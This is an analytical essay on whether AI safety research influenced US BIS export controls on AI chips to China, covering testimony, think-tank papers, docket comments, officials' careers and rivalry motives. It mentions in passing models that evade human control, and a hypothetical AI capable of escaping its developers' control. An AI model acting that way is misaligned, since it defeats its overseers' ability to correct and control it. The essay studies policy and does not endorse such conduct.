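Matheny came closest to the question about networked chips. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), his March 8 testimony to a Senate committee, he said the government should consider tracking where high-performance AI hardware goes and what its owners use it for. In April he also recommended controls built into chips. He suggested strong export controls, with licences for harmless uses of chips that could be slowed down remotely if necessary.

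BIS's request resembles these ideas only broadly. Matheny's chip controls would presumably let a developer with good safeguards train a large model, whereas BIS wanted a limit that would stop even a careful buyer from training one. BIS's sample design also needed no remote intervention, because the manufacturer would fix the limit in advance. Neither of BIS's figures, 256 chips and 1 gigabyte per second, appears in Matheny's testimony. The resemblance is some evidence for the method claim but almost none for the wording claim.

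A reporting requirement separate from the export controls matches an earlier proposal much more closely. In April 2023 Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. Six months later Biden ordered such reports, and in 2024 BIS proposed detailed rules for them under the same act.

The training thresholds are similar too. Matheny suggested 10²⁷ "bit operations". If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, not far below the government's 10²⁶. The thresholds for reporting clusters are much further apart, at more than 1,000 AI chips in Matheny's proposal and roughly 100,000 H100s in the government's. He may also have been repeating an idea from the White House, where he had worked.

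CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* probably did not first alert the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to the fact that Chinese users could rent restricted chips. Comments on the 2022 rule were due by January 31, 2023, and one commenter had pointed out the problem (BIS, 2023). The CSET paper came out more than three months after that deadline, and CNAS (2023) listed it on May 16. The commenter could still have been a researcher, since BIS did not name commenters in the rule.

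CSET suggested "Know Your Customer" rules for cloud companies as a possible remedy. It said that these companies did not have to find out where their customers were or which chips those customers used, and that controls would probably fail until this changed. It planned further work on such rules with CNAS. In October BIS asked cloud companies how they would identify a customer who was developing a large model. But "Know Your Customer" is a standard term in banking, and BIS's regulations already contained guidance for exporters under that name, so the phrase is weak evidence that BIS borrowed from CSET.

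The leaders of the House select committee on China, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had pressed for similar changes in a letter to Raimondo in late July (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). They asked her to lower the limit on the speed of links between chips, so that "clever engineering" could not get round it, and to address Chinese companies' use of the cloud. BIS went further on links and dropped the link condition altogether. The letter shows that politicians focused on China could raise the same issues without any concern about AI safety.

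Two other publications appeared too late to have had much effect. One of them, CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023), came out ten days before BIS released the rule. It called the existing controls too blunt and warned that they could erode American companies' dominance in chips, which it described as a way to govern AI in future.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) appeared in the same month as the rule. It proposed checks on cloud customers to address the "security and safety risks" of highly capable models, warn of sudden advances and close gaps in the export controls. Researchers often circulate drafts months before they publish, so officials may have seen either text earlier, but the publication dates alone cannot show whether they did.

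### What the docket comments add

Comments that people sent to BIS after October 2023 cannot explain why BIS asked its questions. They do show how specialists understood them.

In its January response to the cloud question, CSET (2024) distinguished two aims. One was to keep Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls, which fitted the reasons BIS had given. The other was to monitor large models that anyone might develop in the cloud. CSET wrote that the second "extends far beyond those articulated in the export controls" and matched the broader goals of Biden's executive order on AI. This is the best contemporary support for the view that a safety concern had entered the rule. But CSET took BIS's wording at face value, and BIS had introduced the subject elsewhere in the rule as a problem of Chinese evasion.

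CSET also said that it knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern", and that a model's dangerous abilities may appear only late in training or after people start using it. It suggested that BIS could avoid this difficulty by treating all large models alike and deciding according to the customer, since a Chinese company's model might warrant more concern than a British one's. Decisions would then have depended on the customer's country rather than on the model's abilities.

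Heim and Egan also answered the cloud question in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. Lennart Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies AI policy, but both wrote in a personal capacity. They recommended their own scheme for customer checks and told BIS that cloud companies could measure each customer's computing power from ordinary billing records. They gave BIS military and national security reasons. Like Matheny, they seem to have chosen their arguments to suit the audience.

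Groups that campaign on AI risks welcomed the rule. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to BIS* praised the request for technical solutions and introduced the institute's own project on controls built into chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Revised 2023 AI Hardware Export Controls* (2024) supported the new classification of chips because the old one had let some of the best chips reach China. Their approval shows that the controls suited people with safety concerns, but such people may have had no part in shaping them.

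CNAS (2024) pointed out that developers can fairly cheaply build specialised models in the fields that worried BIS, using hardware that BIS did not control, such as gaming chips. If BIS already knew this, it must have been more worried about large general-purpose models than about narrow military software.

Not all AI governance researchers saw the request about networked chips as a safety measure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes export controls as a blunt instrument that also blocks legitimate uses, and assumes that BIS wanted a way to separate legitimate uses from malicious ones. It also reports considerable disagreement over whether limits on networked chips would work, because of worries about confidentiality and circumvention.

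The wording most likely to come from safety research is "dual-use foundation model". BIS used a version of the phrase thirteen days before Biden signed the order that defined it. The White House reviewed BIS's rule before publication, so both texts probably got the phrase from the same source there. Biden's definition includes models that evade human control, so people worried about that risk probably influenced it. If so, safety research may have indirectly influenced BIS's wording. That would still be weak evidence of BIS's motive, because BIS used the phrase in an argument about Chinese weapons.

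### From research bodies to the White House

The evidence is strongest for the method claim, and it comes from the careers of the officials involved. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote papers at CSET urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen American security. By 2021 these four and Matheny had joined the Biden administration, where they and other former CSET staff worked across the National Security Council and the White House science office.

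They began work on controls almost at once. The administration's leaders had already asked for restrictions on chipmaking equipment during the transition. With Sullivan's backing, the group turned its ideas into a plan, which it later expanded to cover AI chips and use the foreign direct product rule. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

People from outside research bodies supplied much of the method. It is harder to say whether they were "safety-minded", as the claim requires. Matheny's testimony shows that he was by 2023, but he gave it after the first rule and after leaving the White House. After leaving office, Buchanan said he valued an American lead partly for the influence it would give over how AI turned out, which is at most a partial safety reason. Where people used to work is weak evidence of what they fear, and The Wire China describes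 the CSET reports as being about control over China's supply.

Press reports on funding suggest another route of influence. On the day BIS released its 2023 rules, Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico investigation reporting that Open Philanthropy, a large donor to work on AI risks, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was also CSET's founding donor. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, it gave the first $2.9 million to the Horizon Institute, which also places fellows in government.

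The Examiner wrote in its headline that the nonprofit "secured influence", but money and placements show only that it had access. To show that it influenced a chip rule, we would need to know whether a fellow worked on the rule, what the fellow proposed and whether anyone accepted the proposal.

The Examiner also reports that national security hawks and effective altruists, whose movement worries a great deal about AI risks, tend to support export controls for the same reasons: to limit China's military use of AI and to secure hardware for American companies. If so, it is hard to tell from an adviser's support for the controls which camp the adviser belongs to.

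### The case for rivalry

Rivalry with China can explain nearly every step towards the controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended export controls on China in a report to Congress. Its purpose was to strengthen American security, so its recommendation would make sense even if none of its members had worried about unsafe AI.

Officials had also used most of the tools before 2022. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Allen, quoted in The Wire China, calls that first attempt humbling, because suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded with a foreign direct product rule that covered Huawei's suppliers abroad. It also added SMIC to the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China.

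McGuire told The Wire China that he and his colleagues had seen a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to exploit it. By his account, the method came partly from analysts and partly from officials acting against Huawei.

Estevez gave a similar account in June 2026 in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said the controls continued what the first Trump administration had begun. He attributed them to the importance of AI for autonomy, command and logistics in future wars, and compared access to the best chips with having better radar.

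He also described the checklist that his team went through before each major control:

1. What is the control for? (Here, to slow down AI development for military uses in China.)
2. Is it likely to work?
3. Can officials enforce it?
4. How will it affect industry?
5. Does the United States need its allies?
6. How is the other side likely to retaliate?

Neither the checklist nor the rest of the interview mentions AI that is dangerous no matter who builds it. By then Estevez no longer had to clear his words with anyone, so this omission is stronger evidence against the influence of safety concerns than the same omission from a preamble. But he had spent most of his career in the Defense Department and had his own record to defend. He may also have known less than White House staff about why they wanted the controls.

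Outside research often gave the same reasons as the government. CSET's explainer on the 2023 rule described the controls as a way to blunt China's military modernization and maintain American military leadership. A week after BIS released the rule, CNAS (2023) published a report that explained how chip smuggling could help Chinese laboratories keep pace with American ones. The same report named biological, chemical and cyber dangers from advanced models, so it included both rivalry and misuse as reasons for restricting chips.

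CSET also opposed a measure that its critics might expect it to have promoted. In both 2023 and 2024, it advised against stopping Chinese companies from renting chips in the cloud. It argued that foreign cloud companies would replace American ones, that China would develop its own chips faster, and that the US government would lose a way to observe Chinese AI work. The remote access rule of November 2026 went against this advice, though a different administration issued it. The rule required licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. People at one think tank can disagree, but CSET's opposition fits poorly with the idea that BIS simply carried out its programme.

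### Would the controls have differed?

Nobody can know what the government would have decided without CSET and the NSCAI. Given the earlier restrictions, any administration would probably have tightened the controls on SMIC and on chipmaking equipment. A nationwide limit on AI chips is less certain, because the Trump administration had mostly restricted particular companies. The former researchers may well have made a difference there, since they added chips to the plan.

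The timing allows for a safety motive but doesn't require one. Biden approved the controls by early 2022, well before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject, so anyone who supported them for safety reasons must already have been worried about AI, as some researchers were. But two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the measures being planned against China should not be used against Russia. His question treats the measures as a weapon against rivals.

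A dispute over the 2023 thresholds shows how hard it is to isolate anyone's effect. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China. The White House and the three other departments involved refused. If former CSET staff led the White House's opposition, they may have helped to tighten the rule. But the three departments might have blocked the proposal without them, and all the opponents may have objected for military reasons.

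### How analysts read the evidence

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes one of the strongest claims that safety research influenced the controls. It traces them to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, and to the belief that Washington should exploit chokepoints in technology. It says that AI alignment circles first popularised the idea of computing power as a strategic chokepoint, and mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford.

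This account supports the claim about method, though McGuire's recollection and the Huawei case suggest another origin for the chokepoint idea. The Cairo Review opposes the controls, so it has a reason to trace them to a small group with unusual fears. Campaigners on AI risk also have a reason to exaggerate their own influence.

Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential bodies outside government in thinking through the policy. He has followed the controls closely and supports them, and he was praising the two bodies' analysis, not their views on AI safety. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing CSET's influence with that of safety research.

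Haydn Belfield, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, saw the 2022 and 2023 rules as the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. The comparison with nuclear weapons can suggest either a safety motive or a selfish one, because non-proliferation treats a technology as more dangerous the more countries have it, but also serves nuclear powers' interest in keeping others out. A former official who complained to The Wire China about the loss of technical staff under Trump made the same comparison without mentioning unsafe AI.

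By 2026 the debate had shifted to the motives of people who opposed chip sales to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued that former Biden officials' objections depend on superintelligence arriving soon. That may be true of some of these officials but, as with Sullivan's remarks on transformative AI, it would not show that they thought AI was unsafe.

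David Feith, a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, defended the controls without any such premise. He told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) that they were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. He was advocating to senators who were weighing American dominance in AI, so his testimony may not include all his reasons.

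### Records that would be better evidence

Several kinds of record would separate the four claims better than public reasons can.

| Record | What to look for | Claims it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the rules | When "frontier" and "dual-use" first appear, and who added them | Wording |
| Memoranda between departments | The reasons each department gave for a threshold | Motive, difference |
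| Dated records of meetings | Contact with researchers shortly before an idea enters a draft | Method, wording |
| Interviews | What officials read, and which options they rejected | All four |
| Comparison of texts | Unusual phrases, figures or mistakes that two texts share | Wording |

Some of this work can be done with public documents. BIS asked commenters on its rules to file under their own names, so a researcher could look up who raised the cloud problem in the comments on the 2022 rule. A researcher could also search earlier papers for the design with 256 chips and a limit of 1 gigabyte per second. An unusual figure is much better evidence of borrowing than a common word. Suppose the probability that BIS would repeat such a figure is 0.3 if it had drawn on a certain paper and 0.01 if it had not. A match would then raise the estimated probability that BIS had used the paper from 30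 percent, the same starting point as before, to about 93 percent.

Drafts would be especially useful for the October 2023 controls, because someone may have added the language about frontier AI late. A draft with names and dates could show whether that language came from BIS, the White House or another department, but not why the person who added it wanted it there.

Internal memoranda would be the best evidence of motive, because officials write them to persuade colleagues who know the same classified information and can challenge weak arguments. The dispute over the A800 must have produced some. The claim that safety concerns motivated the controls would be much stronger if the White House argued that a slower chip could still train a model capable of escaping its developers' control. It would be much weaker if every department argued only about Chinese weapons and America's lead, since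 officials didn't have to worry about the WTO or the wording of ECRA in internal discussions.

Interviews raise further problems, because by 2026 the participants knew how AI had developed and which of their early views looked wise, and many had new employers or reputations to protect. An interviewer could reduce these problems by asking specific questions about particular decisions, such as which papers an official had read before choosing a threshold, and checking the answers against calendars and emails. Asking officials whether they cared about AI safety in 2022 would be less useful, because few would want to say no in 2026.
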